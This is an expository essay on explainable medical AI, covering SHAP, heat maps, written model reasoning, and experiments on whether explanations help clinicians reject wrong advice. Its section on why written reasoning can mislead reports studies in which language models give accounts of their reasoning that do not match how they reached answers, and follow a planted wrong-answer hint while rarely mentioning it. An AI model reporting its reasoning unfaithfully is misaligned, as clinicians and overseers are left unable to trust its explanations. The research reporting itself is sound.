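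Feature attribution, a common way to explain risk scores, gives each input a share of the prediction. One method, SHAP, calculates the shares with a rule from game theory for dividing winnings among players. An invented sepsis model, for example, has two inputs, heart rate and lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen). The model's average prediction is a 10% risk. For one patient, it predicts 30% from lactate alone, 16% from heart rate alone and 40% from both. Lactate adds 20 percentage points if it comes first and 24 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 22 points. Heart rate adds 6 or 10, for an average of 8. Together they account for the 30-point difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction. With more inputs, SHAP averages over every possible order, or approximates that average because the number of orders grows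 so quickly.

To estimate what the model would predict without the heart rate, the software usually substitutes heart rates from other patients. Some of the resulting combinations would never occur in a real person, and the shares depend on which patients supplied the values. LIME instead makes many altered copies of the patient's record, collects the model's prediction for each and fits a simple weighted sum to the copies closest to the patient. Because the methods measure slightly different things, they can produce conflicting lists of risk factors, like those that Rahman and colleagues showed to intensive care staff.

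Even when an explanation correctly reports each input's share of a prediction, a clinician can misread it. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, point out that SHAP and LIME show which inputs counted most but not the associations the model has learned. A bar that reads "lactate, +22" could come from a model that has learned to treat lactate as a sign of poor circulation, or from one that has learned that doctors mostly measure lactate in patients who already look ill. A clinician who sees the bar may assume the physiological explanation. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* notes that such methods also do not establish biological mechanisms or causes.

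Heat maps have a similar weakness. One way to make them is to calculate how much the classifier's output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Another is to cover one patch of the image at a time and record how far the output falls. Either way, the map shows where the classifier was sensitive, but not what it detected there. A bright patch over a mole could reflect the mole's ragged border or a pen mark the dermatologist drew beside it, and a dermatologist thinking about the border will naturally assume that the border caused it.

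Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, object more generally that a heat map does not remove the opacity, because it is produced by a second procedure that the physician can access no better than the classifier. Researchers can test a heat map, for instance by altering the bright region to see whether the output changes. But a physician who trusts the map because it has passed such tests is relying on its track record, which is what Durán and Jongsma recommend for the classifier itself.

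### Why written reasoning can mislead

A language model writes its reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, one word or part of a word at a time, choosing each based on everything before it. If it writes its reasons before its answer, they help shape the answer, but their influence may be large or very small, and the text can look the same either way.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, say that for reasoning to be faithful, each stated step should matter to the answer, the answer should depend on the steps, and the steps should omit no important cause. They also ask for logically sound steps, although they accept that a model could faithfully report bad reasoning. Models' stated reasoning often fails to meet these requirements. In one experiment they describe, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by looking up a rough answer, but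 when asked how, it described the school method of carrying the one. Barez and colleagues think such mismatches arise because these models compute along many paths at once, while a written account follows one. They also found that 14 of 35 medical AI papers in their sample relied on written reasoning as a true account of what the model did.

Afolabi and colleagues tested three commercial models from 2025 (ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing examination. Each model gave as many as five reasons for its answer and quoted the words in the question that supported each one. When the researchers blanked out one quoted passage at a time and asked again, the answer changed only about 10% of the time.

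This does not prove that the other 90% of the reasons had no effect on the answers. Examination questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis. One question describes a baby with silver hair and unusual white blood cells, and a model that used both clues could still reach the diagnosis if either one were removed. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing one passage at a time can only set a lower bound. They also report that blanking out passages corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoiled right ones, which they consider a likely sign of unfaithful reasoning. But ChatGPT had only eight wrong answers to correct, and overall accuracy fell slightly for all three models.

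Their other main result is harder to explain away. When the researchers added a line naming a wrong option as the correct answer, the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the added line in their reasons. Claude mentioned it about half the time but followed it about as often as the others.

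A doctor who types "probably migraine" into a chatbot is also giving a hint, if a weaker one. If the model follows it, the doctor gets their own guess back with medical reasons attached. However, a subtler influence, placing the right answer at option B in every worked example, had led older models to wrong answers but made almost no difference to the models tested here.

Another way to test written reasoning is to change the patient's details. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, edited medical questions, for example by reversing a symptom or changing the patient's age. When they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness" in one question, the model Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about the acute illness and chose the same drug. Across 11 models, for 72.9% of such edits, the answer stayed the same and the new detail never appeared in the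 reasoning.

Keeping the old answer after an edit was usually acceptable. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and never agreed that an edit had clearly changed the right answer. Still, a careful clinician would expect the reasoning to mention that the patient no longer has a fever. Xu and colleagues also found that damaging the written steps hardly changed accuracy, and that the models they could test without written steps did about as well. They call the reasoning "decorative", meaning that it does not drive the answer. This is a weaker claim than calling it unfaithful, and decorative reasoning may still help a reader. Most of the models were small or old, and all the questions were multiple choice.

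Written steps may matter more when the problem is hard. Barez and colleagues discuss the view that a model needs to write out its working to solve complex tasks, and they suggest judging faithfulness task by task. Assessing a patient with four interacting diseases may depend more on written steps than answering an examination question does, but neither medical study tested such cases.

A doctor can also read written reasoning as an argument about the patient, without assuming that it is faithful. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) notes that an answer can be complete and correct even though the stated reasons did not cause it. Suppose a model advises against a drug because the patient's kidney function is 25 and the label rules the drug out below 30. The doctor can look up both numbers, and if they are right, the advice stands however the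 model reached it. Nearly all of the assurance comes from looking them up, and the argument's coherence alone still has a likelihood ratio near 1.

### Good data and the wrong patient

An AI system trained on a large, accurate dataset can still be wrong for a particular patient, even if it had excellent test results.

The patient may belong to a group with few cases in the data. In a hypothetical test on 10,000 patients, 500 of them from a minority group, a system that is right for 93% of the majority and 73% of the minority has an overall accuracy of 92%. A brochure could truthfully print that figure, which implies odds of more than 11 to 1 that the system is right. For a patient from the minority group, the odds before any test of the system's reasons are less than 3 to 1. Language models can also respond badly to a patient's age or sex. In Xu and colleagues' study, changing only such a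 detail in one case resembling sepsis led a model to classify it as non-urgent.

Data can also go out of date. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, imagine a cancer system that learns to predict serious disease in patients who live near a toxic factory. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the system's predictions don't change, so it overdiagnoses people from that postcode. Some of them have surgery for tumours that would never have harmed them. Nobody notices, because a patient who recovers from an unnecessary operation looks like a success. Changes in treatment, testing or record-keeping can have the same effect, as can moving a system to another hospital, which happened with sepsis models. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, list new populations, new institutions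 and new data among the familiar reasons why performance falls.

Clinicians can recheck at the bedside a wrong input, such as the reading from a loose finger probe. It is much harder to recognise a shortcut, a pattern that predicts well in the training data for reasons that have little to do with the disease. If dermatologists tend to lay a ruler beside the moles that worry them, a classifier can score well by detecting rulers. External validation may expose this shortcut at a clinic where nobody uses rulers, but it won't expose a shortcut that works everywhere.

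In a well-known example that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015, models trained to predict deaths from pneumonia learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the data because doctors sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment lowered their death rate. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have sent home some of the patients in most danger. The data were accurate, but the prediction held only for patients who got the usual care. Validation at a second hospital with the same policy would have confirmed the pattern. Doctors spotted the problem because one of the models produced rules they could read, and the rule about asthma made no sense to them.

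### Is tested reliability enough?

People who want medical AI to be understandable often cite the pneumonia example. Others think clinicians should ask whether a system works instead of asking for explanations. The philosopher Alex John London defended a version of this view in 2019. According to Mattioli and Pelillo (2026) in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, London argues that medicine often succeeds without good causal models by relying on associations that testing has confirmed, so accuracy should come before explanation.

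Much in medical history supports this view. Doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. They have also harmed patients by acting on explanations that made sense. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing the breast and the chest muscles beneath it, because they expected that taking out more tissue would stop the cancer from returning. Trials later showed that smaller operations worked as well.

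Durán and Jongsma call their position computational reliabilism. It holds that a physician is justified in believing an output if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody can follow that process. The evidence for reliability includes tests against known answers and experimental data, checks that a result is not an artefact of the model, the record of past successes and failures, and expert judgement. The theory tolerates occasional errors, as *From understanding to justifying* notes in applying it to forensic AI. A physician can therefore be justified in believing an output that is wrong for a particular patient.

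In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar conclusion from the failures of explanation methods. They consider thorough internal and external validation a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations, and warn against making explainability a requirement for clinical use. In a 2021 article quoted by HealthExec, Boris Babic and colleagues call the enthusiasm for explainability in healthcare "likely overstated".

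Neither group wants to abolish explanations. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using them to audit systems for flaws and biases. This makes sense because an auditor looking at a thousand heat maps can notice that the classifier keeps highlighting the ruler, which a doctor with one patient probably cannot. Babic and colleagues also make an exception where fair procedure matters, as it might in allocating donor organs. There they might give up some accuracy for a model whose workings people can follow from the start.

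The opposing case begins with responsibility. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* contrasts relying on a bridge with trusting a colleague, who has made commitments and can be held accountable for breaking them. An algorithm cannot be held accountable, so the clinician must be, and "the score was high" is a poor answer to give a bereaved family. Mattioli and Pelillo cite Christian Herzog, who argues that trust also needs justification, transparency and accountability, and Florian Boge and Axel Mosig, who want explanations to offer testable causal hypotheses. In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch expect the problem to get worse as AI improves. They argue that if AI surpasses doctors, doctors will have a professional duty, other things being equal, to align their verdicts with those of systems they cannot understand.

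Véliz and colleagues add that a black box can hide value judgements. An algorithm that recommends a course of chemotherapy may contain an assumption about how much pain a few more months of life are worth. Neither the doctor nor the patient can find the assumption, so they can't disagree with it.

Durán and Jongsma answer much of this well by separating believing an output from acting on it. Suppose a reliable system predicts that a premature baby will develop sepsis. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects, and both can say they are putting safety first. The doctor owes the parents an account of that choice, but can give it without explaining the algorithm, just as doctors answer for using MRI scanners that few of them could explain. Durán and Jongsma attribute the problem of hidden values to a lack of options. A system that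 lists several treatments with their risks leaves the patient a choice even if its ranking is opaque. An unfaithful explanation wouldn't help the doctor answer for the decision, since it may give a reason that had nothing to do with the output.

Reliabilism has more trouble with the individual patient. A system's reliability is measured over a group of cases, and every patient belongs to many groups. Whether the system that is 92% accurate overall and 73% accurate for a minority is reliable depends on the group chosen, and for most combinations of age, illness and ancestry nobody has published a figure. A system can also stop being reliable, as it did when the imaginary factory closed. A doctor who could see that the system had weighted the patient's postcode heavily might have remembered the closure, but a validation study alone would have given the doctor no reason to think of it.

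Models that people can understand may also have a practical advantage. Patients need the doctor using the system to be accurate, and doctors may do better with a slightly less accurate model if they can spot its mistakes. *Putting explainable AI in context* cites Cynthia Rudin's claim that an interpretable model can in principle replace any opaque one, and London's reply that interpretable models often take far longer to train. Rudin's claim is easier to believe for a risk score with 20 inputs than for an image classifier with a million pixels as input.

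The evidence on SHAP, heat maps and written reasoning favours London's side on explanations that software adds to single predictions. It does not show that a validation study is enough when treating an individual patient, and the more careful reliabilists do not claim that it is. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma write that physicians should at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable for the diagnostic procedure, and to understand the input data and their quality. Although Durán and Jongsma defend black boxes, their standard is very close to the Atlanta physician's rule. But under their standard, physicians compare the output with the procedure and the patient's data, which they can check, and do not depend on the system's account of how it reached the output.

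## Experiments on whether explanations help clinicians spot wrong advice

Researchers can test whether explanations expose errors by deliberately giving clinicians some wrong advice and showing explanations to only some of the clinicians. If the explanations help, clinicians who see them will reject more of the wrong advice without rejecting more of the right advice. Few experiments can show this. Many measure how much clinicians say they trust the system, or how often they agree with it, and both can rise while clinicians accept just as much wrong advice.

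### Trust, agreement and discrimination

An explanation can increase clinicians' trust (their stated faith in the system), agreement (how much of its advice they follow) or discrimination (how well they tell right advice from wrong). Without better discrimination, more agreement helps patients only if the AI is more accurate than the clinician.

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2023), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, asked 116 clinicians to diagnose magnified photographs of melanomas and harmless moles, first alone, then with an AI's diagnosis, and finally with its diagnosis and its reasons. The AI named features that dermatologists use, such as white lines or black dots near the edge, and outlined where it found them.

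| | AI diagnosis only | AI diagnosis with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust score | 6.72 | 6.95 |
| Agreement with the AI | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Accuracy (average for melanomas and moles) | 72.3% | 73.2% |

The AI's diagnosis helped the clinicians, whose accuracy without it was only 66.2%. Adding the AI's reasons raised accuracy by less than a percentage point, which could easily be chance. The clinicians' trust in the AI and their overall agreement with it rose by more than chance would explain. Their agreement with its wrong diagnoses rose by nearly five percentage points, but that could also be chance.

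If the system was right about four in five of these images, as it was in a separate test, clinicians' agreement with its right diagnoses rose only from about 81% to 82% when they saw the reasons. Without the reasons, clinicians were roughly 1.3 times as likely to agree with a right diagnosis as with a wrong one (the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule). With the reasons, the ratio was roughly 1.2. These estimates are rough, but they don't suggest that the reasons helped clinicians tell right diagnoses from wrong ones.

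Chanda and colleagues report that trust rose by 17.5%, which seems far larger than the change in the average score. They probably averaged percentage changes, which count a rise from 2 to 4 as 100% but a fall from 4 to 2 as only 50%. The clinicians also trusted the AI's uncertain diagnoses as much as its confident ones, even though the display showed how certain the AI was.

Heat maps for brain scans produced a similar result. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heat map as well. The prediction improved their accuracy, but the further gain from the heat map was too small to distinguish from chance.

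Clinicians' own reports of whether an explanation helped them are a poor measure of whether it did. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive care doctors prescribed fluid and a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. Seeing an AI's suggested doses shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from what doctors prescribed for the same patients without help. When the AI also listed the factors that mattered most, the shift was 85 millilitres an hour. The doctors' reports of how useful they found the list were unrelated to how closely they followed the advice.

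Several of those doctors said the listed factors did not seem physiologically plausible, so for them the reasons failed the "logical sense" test. But the doctors as a group still moved about as far towards the AI's dose as they did when given no reasons. This experiment can't show whether they should have moved less, because nobody knows the best dose for such patients.

*Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) compared local explanations of AI advice on chest X-rays, which concern the image at hand, with global ones, which concern how the system works in general. The type of explanation affected physicians' diagnostic performance and trust, even when they were unaware of the effect.

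Reviews of this research depend on what the studies measured. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) searched five databases and included 82 studies in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*. They note that most papers in the field measure understanding, trust and performance. An overall performance score can rise because clinicians accept more right advice, even if they also accept more wrong advice. The review also excluded 19 studies that used a simulated AI, although simulation is the easiest way to introduce errors deliberately.

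In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 53 of 140 studies dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty. Of these, 38 reported better interpretability and diagnostic accuracy, and 22 found that some formats increased mental effort or led to over-reliance. These counts add up to more than 53, so some studies must have reported both.

### When all the advice is right

Some of the most favourable results come from experiments that contained no wrong advice. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 222 physicians a set of chest X-rays, each with a correct diagnosis attached. For some X-rays, the advice included marks showing where the problem was. The marks improved the accuracy of emergency and internal medicine physicians by 5.7%. Radiologists improved by 3.4%, which could be due to chance.

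This gain is worthwhile because physicians who are not radiologists often have to read X-rays themselves, and with the marks they did about as well as the radiologists. But the experiment cannot show whether explanations help anyone catch an error. The result would have been the same if the marks had simply made physicians more willing to accept any advice, which would do harm when the advice was wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has the same limitation, which its discussion acknowledges.

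### Heat maps from biased models

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan directly tested whether clinicians could spot wrong AI advice in an experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023. They showed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants the records and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians had to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each clinician saw some predictions from a reasonably accurate model and some from models the researchers had deliberately trained to be biased. Half also saw a heat map of the X-ray with each prediction.

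Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points on its own and by 4.4 with heat maps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points on their own and by 9.1 with heat maps. That improvement of about two points with heat maps could be chance. Their true effect could be anywhere from slightly reducing accuracy to recovering about seven of the 11.3 points lost.

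The result is surprising because the explanations showed the models' faults. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted areas of low bone density, which is a sign of age and unrelated to pneumonia. To spot the fault from a heat map, a clinician had to see that the highlighted area lay over bone, work out that the model was using bone to guess the patient's age, and discount the prediction. Jabbour said that the clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

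Doctors did catch the error in the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective, but that model's rule was written in words. A written explanation such as "Pneumonia is likely because the patient is over 80" would probably have aroused more suspicion than a patch of colour over the ribs.

### Written reasons

A written explanation can make an AI's bad reasoning easier to recognise, but it can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested both possibilities with 85 doctors and medical students who had training in chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each participant assessed 80 X-rays with an AI that was right 70% of the time. For 20 of the X-rays, the AI gave only its finding. For the other 60, it added a heat map, a written explanation or both.

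Because the model had learned to write explanations from real radiology reports, they sounded like a colleague's, including the hedges. The model also chose its finding before writing the explanation, so when the finding was wrong, it still wrote reasons to support it.

Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was factually correct, which is separate from whether the diagnosis was right. For example, an explanation can accurately describe a shadow on the lung but attribute it to the wrong disease. Kayser and colleagues therefore distinguish four kinds of explanation and give an example of each.

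| | Explanation mostly correct | Explanation mostly incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | Convincing: participants accepted a correct finding of pneumonia | Confusing: participants did worse on a correct finding of aspiration (inhaled food or fluid) than with no explanation |
| AI wrong | Misleading: participants accepted a false finding of bleeding in the lung | Revealing: participants rejected a false finding of a partly collapsed lung |

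When a wrong finding came with reasons that did not match the X-ray, participants noticed and did better than with the finding alone. This is good evidence for the rule that advice should make sense. But judging advice by its reasons made participants do worse when the finding was right and the reasons were poor, and it did not protect them when a wrong finding came with good reasons.

Overall, written explanations alone led to over-reliance. Adding a heat map reduced it, and the combination was the most useful of the formats tested. Perhaps the map showed participants which part of the image to compare with the text.

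Kayser and colleagues selected their cases so that good and bad explanations were about equally common, so it is hard to know how often revealing explanations occur in practice. Their model was also fairly simple, and newer language models can make a wrong answer sound more sensible.

Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians about written, visual and combined explanations. Of these, 88% agreed that an AI should explain its diagnosis, and the physicians most liked a written report with a box drawn on the image. Worryingly, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses that came with explanations, though physicians who trust a diagnosis in a survey might not treat a patient for it.

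A smaller study, *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024), had six radiology experts judge a model that scored visible characteristics of an image and showed typical examples of them. When the model's prediction was wrong, they trusted it more with an explanation than without one. This suggests that explanations can increase trust in wrong advice, although they are meant to reduce it. Six participants are too few to settle the question.

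The format in which a model presents its reasoning may matter a good deal. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a trade article, summarises a 2026 experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues on how radiologists use language models. Step-by-step reasoning led to the best diagnoses and to more appropriate reliance on the model. A differential diagnosis, the list of possible diseases that doctors are used to writing, made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

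One possible reason is that a radiologist can check each step against the image and stop at the one that doesn't match, while a list gives them little to check. If so, the steps could be useful even when they don't reflect how the model reached its answer.

Examples can also help clinicians spot wrong advice. In *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021) used a method called Bayesian Teaching to explain an AI's diagnoses of pneumothorax, or air trapped around the lung. The method selects example images meant to teach a person how the AI classifies. Medical experts who saw the examples could predict the AI's diagnoses and were more willing to approve correct diagnoses than wrong ones. Experts can often recognize a wrong diagnosis without help, so this difference alone does not show how much the examples contributed.

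### Errors that clinicians can see without an explanation

Clinicians sometimes reject wrong advice at a much higher rate, and the explanation may contribute little to this. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher who played the nurse. For each of six patients with sepsis, the physician chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, then saw the doses an AI recommended and decided again. Two of the six recommendations were dangerous. One was to sharply increase the vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

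The physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Their decision to let a recommendation through therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 4, well above any in the melanoma study. When the nurse followed a script to persuade them to change their minds, they did so only 5% of the time. About two in five of the recommendations they stopped were safe, although a safe dose is not necessarily the best one.

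Beside each recommendation, the screen displayed four explanations:

- how much better the AI rated this dose than the alternatives
- the predicted change in the risk of death
- the five factors that counted most
- the three past cases that had most influenced the AI

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, tracked the gaze of 19 of the physicians. They fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe scenarios and 704 times in safe ones. Most of the extra attention went to the recommended dose. They fixated on each explanation 94 times in unsafe scenarios and 75 times in safe ones, a difference too small to be conclusive with so few people.

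The physicians also didn't look more at the chart or the monitor after an unsafe recommendation. They had just examined the patient and chosen their own dose, so an extreme recommendation probably looked wrong immediately. This fits the idea that clinicians can judge advice better by comparing it with their own prior opinion than by reading its stated reasons. But every physician saw the explanations, so the experiment can't rule out that the explanations helped.

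Festor and colleagues acknowledge that extreme doses may have made the unsafe advice easier to catch. A dose that was 30% too high would have been a harder test, and probably a more realistic one. The experiment is still useful to compare with Jabbour and colleagues', because a trained physician could see the fault in the intensive care recommendation without help. Jabbour and colleagues' biased models often gave a diagnosis that was plausible for the patient, and clinicians had to use the heat map to find the fault in how the model had reached it.

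### Sending clinicians back to the image

Some explanations show the clinician where to check. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, asked 56 medical students and doctors whether chest X-rays showed pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). The AI's advice was wrong in 6 of 24 cases. Half the participants could open an "evidence card" that listed a region to inspect and the signs to look for, such as a blunted angle between the ribs and the diaphragm. The card had no heat map, confidence score or further argument for the AI's answer.

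When the advice was wrong, participants who had the cards looked back and forth between the advice and the X-ray 8.5 times per case, compared with 6.0 times for those without them. They also spent 5.1 seconds looking at the X-ray, compared with 4.3. The table shows what happened next in the cases with wrong advice. A "check" means the participant zoomed in, inspected part of the image closely or opened the card.

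| What happened to wrong advice | No evidence card | Evidence card available |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted without a recorded check | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Accepted after a check | 11.3% | 12.5% |
| Rejected after a check | 17.3% | 25.0% |
| Rejected without a recorded check | 33.9% | 31.5% |

Overall, participants rejected 56.5% of wrong advice with the cards and 51.2% without them. Han and colleagues do not treat this difference as evidence that the cards improved diagnosis. They are right to be careful, because opening a card counts as a check and only one group had cards.

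The cards seem to have changed where people looked, unlike the explanations in the intensive care study. But looking at the right part of an X-ray helps only if one can recognise what is there. Even with a card available, participants accepted more than four in ten pieces of wrong advice, and a third of those who checked a wrong answer went on to accept it.

### Expertise and time

Experts should therefore gain more from explanations, and in the melanoma study they did, though only slightly. Clinicians with more experience of examining skin under magnification benefited more from the AI's reasons, while those who rarely did such examinations became less accurate when shown those reasons. In the study by Gaube and colleagues, by contrast, marks on X-rays helped the non-radiologists most. These results are compatible because all the advice in that study was correct, whereas the melanoma system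 was often wrong. A physician who cannot judge the reasons does well to accept them if the advice is always right.

Lack of expertise can harm patients when nothing else protects them. Nagendran and colleagues cite a dermatology experiment with 50 general practitioners in which only 10% correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice. In the simulated intensive care unit, junior physicians stopped almost as many unsafe recommendations as senior ones (79% against 83%), and they asked for a second opinion more often (70% of the time against 28%). If each of those requests had led a colleague to stop the unsafe dose, the juniors would have caught 94% and the seniors 91%. Help from a colleague may have helped the juniors more than four explanations on a screen, at least for errors this obvious.

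Time probably matters too, but the evidence is indirect. The physicians in the simulation had no time limit and took more than five minutes per patient on average, while Han's participants looked at each X-ray for a few seconds. The physicians in the simulation caught far more errors, but the errors they faced were also much cruder, so the difference can't be attributed to time alone.

In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed AI advice on breast images. The clinicians first saw only the diagnosis, then also its probability, then the tumour's location, and finally areas of high and low confidence within the tumour. Their accuracy was about 74% with the diagnosis alone and about seven percentage points lower with each of the two displays that showed the location. They took longest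 with the most detailed display, found it harder to understand than the diagnosis alone, and did not trust the AI more when using it.

All the clinicians saw the displays in the same order, so fatigue could account for some of the decline. Rezaeian and colleagues also don't report results for wrong advice separately. Still, their results don't support the idea that more explanation is always better, and they suggest that including a full rationale with every alert could be a problem in practice.

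### What these experiments leave out

Errors are unusually common in these experiments. The AI was wrong in 25% of Han's cases, 30% of Kayser's and a third of Festor's, and half of the AI predictions that Jabbour's clinicians saw came from biased models. Researchers need enough errors to study, but frequent errors give clinicians reason to stay alert, and they may relax on a ward where a system has been right for weeks. The experiments could therefore overstate how much wrong advice clinicians would catch in practice. The comparison between clinicians with and without explanations is less affected, because both groups see the same number of errors.

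The artificial setting can also make clinicians seem worse at spotting wrong advice than they are. Someone reading a case on a computer cannot examine the patient, repeat the blood test, telephone the radiologist or wait an hour to see what happens, so they have little to go on except the case and the AI's reasons. The simulated ward was closer to real work, but clinicians can find few symptoms by examining a mannequin.

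Han and colleagues planted errors by reversing the AI's answer for selected X-rays, and they took the right answer from the labels in a public image collection. If a label was mistaken, a participant who correctly rejected the AI's advice would have been marked wrong. Festor and colleagues invented their doses, and Jabbour and colleagues trained models to have specific biases. Real systems' errors may be less clear-cut, and clinicians who use these systems for months may learn where they fail.

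The decisions in these experiments had no real consequences, which can change behaviour in either direction. Rezaeian and colleagues mention a study in which clinicians became less willing to use AI-generated radiotherapy plans once real patients were involved, even though the plans had proved efficient.

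## Experiments on training-data disclosures and cited sources

The Atlanta physician wanted "robust data" behind AI advice as well as reasons that make sense. A developer can describe the training data and the model's test results, or cite guidelines, trials or textbook passages that support a particular answer. In experiments with each kind of evidence, doctors responded to the information, but not always in proportion to its value.

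### When the model has not seen patients like this one

Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, tested whether doctors choose differently once they know what data a model was trained on. Between January and April 2023 they recruited 32 physicians at two academic centres. Half were residents in internal medicine and the rest worked in blood diseases and cancer. Only three of the 32 had finished their training.

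Every physician treated 12 versions of one invented patient, a 62-year-old man with newly diagnosed multiple myeloma, a cancer of the plasma cells in the bone marrow. The versions differed in how active the man was, whether he had kidney or lung disease, and whether his cancer had high-risk genetics. The physicians chose between "Treatment Red" and "Treatment Blue", rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and then chose again each time they received more information:

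1. the results of a randomised trial, with a banner showing whether this patient would have qualified for it
2. a machine-learning model's predictions of survival and side effects for this patient
3. a description of the model's training data and its test results
4. in three of the cases, the outcome of a further check on the model

The trial and the model were both simulated. The trial always favoured the red treatment, which delayed the cancer's progression for longer than the blue one did and had about the same side effects. The model's predictions varied with the patient.

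Many physicians followed the model before they knew anything about its quality. In one case the patient qualified for the trial and all 32 physicians chose red, but 21 switched to blue when the model predicted no survival benefit from red. In another, where the model also predicted more side effects with red, 28 switched. The experiment required a choice at every step, so physicians who wanted robust data before trusting the advice could not wait for the third step, which described the training data. In both cases they then learned that the model had trained on many similar patients, so switching early may have been hasty but not wrong.

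The four cases that Hussain and colleagues label I to L were the harder test. In these cases, the man had kidney disease and was too frail to have qualified for the trial. At the third step, the physicians learned that the model had not been trained on patients like him.

| Case | The model's prediction | Chose red after the trial | Chose red after the prediction | Chose red after the warning | Changed their choice after the warning |
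|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Red better for survival, side effects as in the trial | 27 | 29 | 24 | 7 |
| J | Red better for survival, more side effects with blue | 21 | 28 | 22 | 6 |
| K | No survival benefit from red, side effects as in the trial | 25 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| L | No survival benefit from red, more side effects with blue | 21 | 27 | 18 | 9 |

In case K, 23 of the 32 physicians (72%) switched from red to blue when they saw the model's prediction. Only three (9.4%) changed their choice of drug after the warning, not all in the same direction, so blue still had 29 votes. The physicians had taken in the warning to some extent, since their average confidence fell from 6.4 to 5.5 and their rating of the model's reliability fell from 5.6 to 4.8.

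The warning made more difference in cases J and L. In J, seven physicians moved to red after the prediction and six moved from red to blue after the warning, so the vote returned almost exactly to what it was when they had seen only the trial. In L, nine physicians switched away from red after the warning. The study made so many comparisons that chance could explain either shift on its own. Across cases I to L, however, physicians changed their choice after the warning 25 times out of 128 (20%), compared with 15 times out of 256 (6%) in the eight cases where they learned that the model had trained on similar patients. Disclosing the training data therefore did influence decisions, and K is the least encouraging of the four cases.

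It isn't clear why K was different. The prediction had raised a doubt about whether red would help this man, and the trial could not resolve that doubt because it had excluded patients as frail as he was. A doctor could reasonably let even a weak doubt decide the choice. But 25 of the physicians had chosen red already knowing that the trial did not cover him. If they had given the model little weight after the warning, many more of them should have gone back to red.

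### A warning and a good score

Hussain and colleagues may have softened the warning by reporting, in the same text, the model's results on myeloma patients from several other institutions. The model had a concordance index of 0.91 for survival and an average area under the curve of 0.92 for side effects. Both measure how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. These scores are very high, but they are averages over all patients.

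One physician said in an interview that they took the warning as "a disclaimer and not a big deal since it had good performance". The same physician felt more confident because the disclosure was honest. A developer who admits a weakness may deserve more trust in general, but this weakness was a reason to trust the prediction less.

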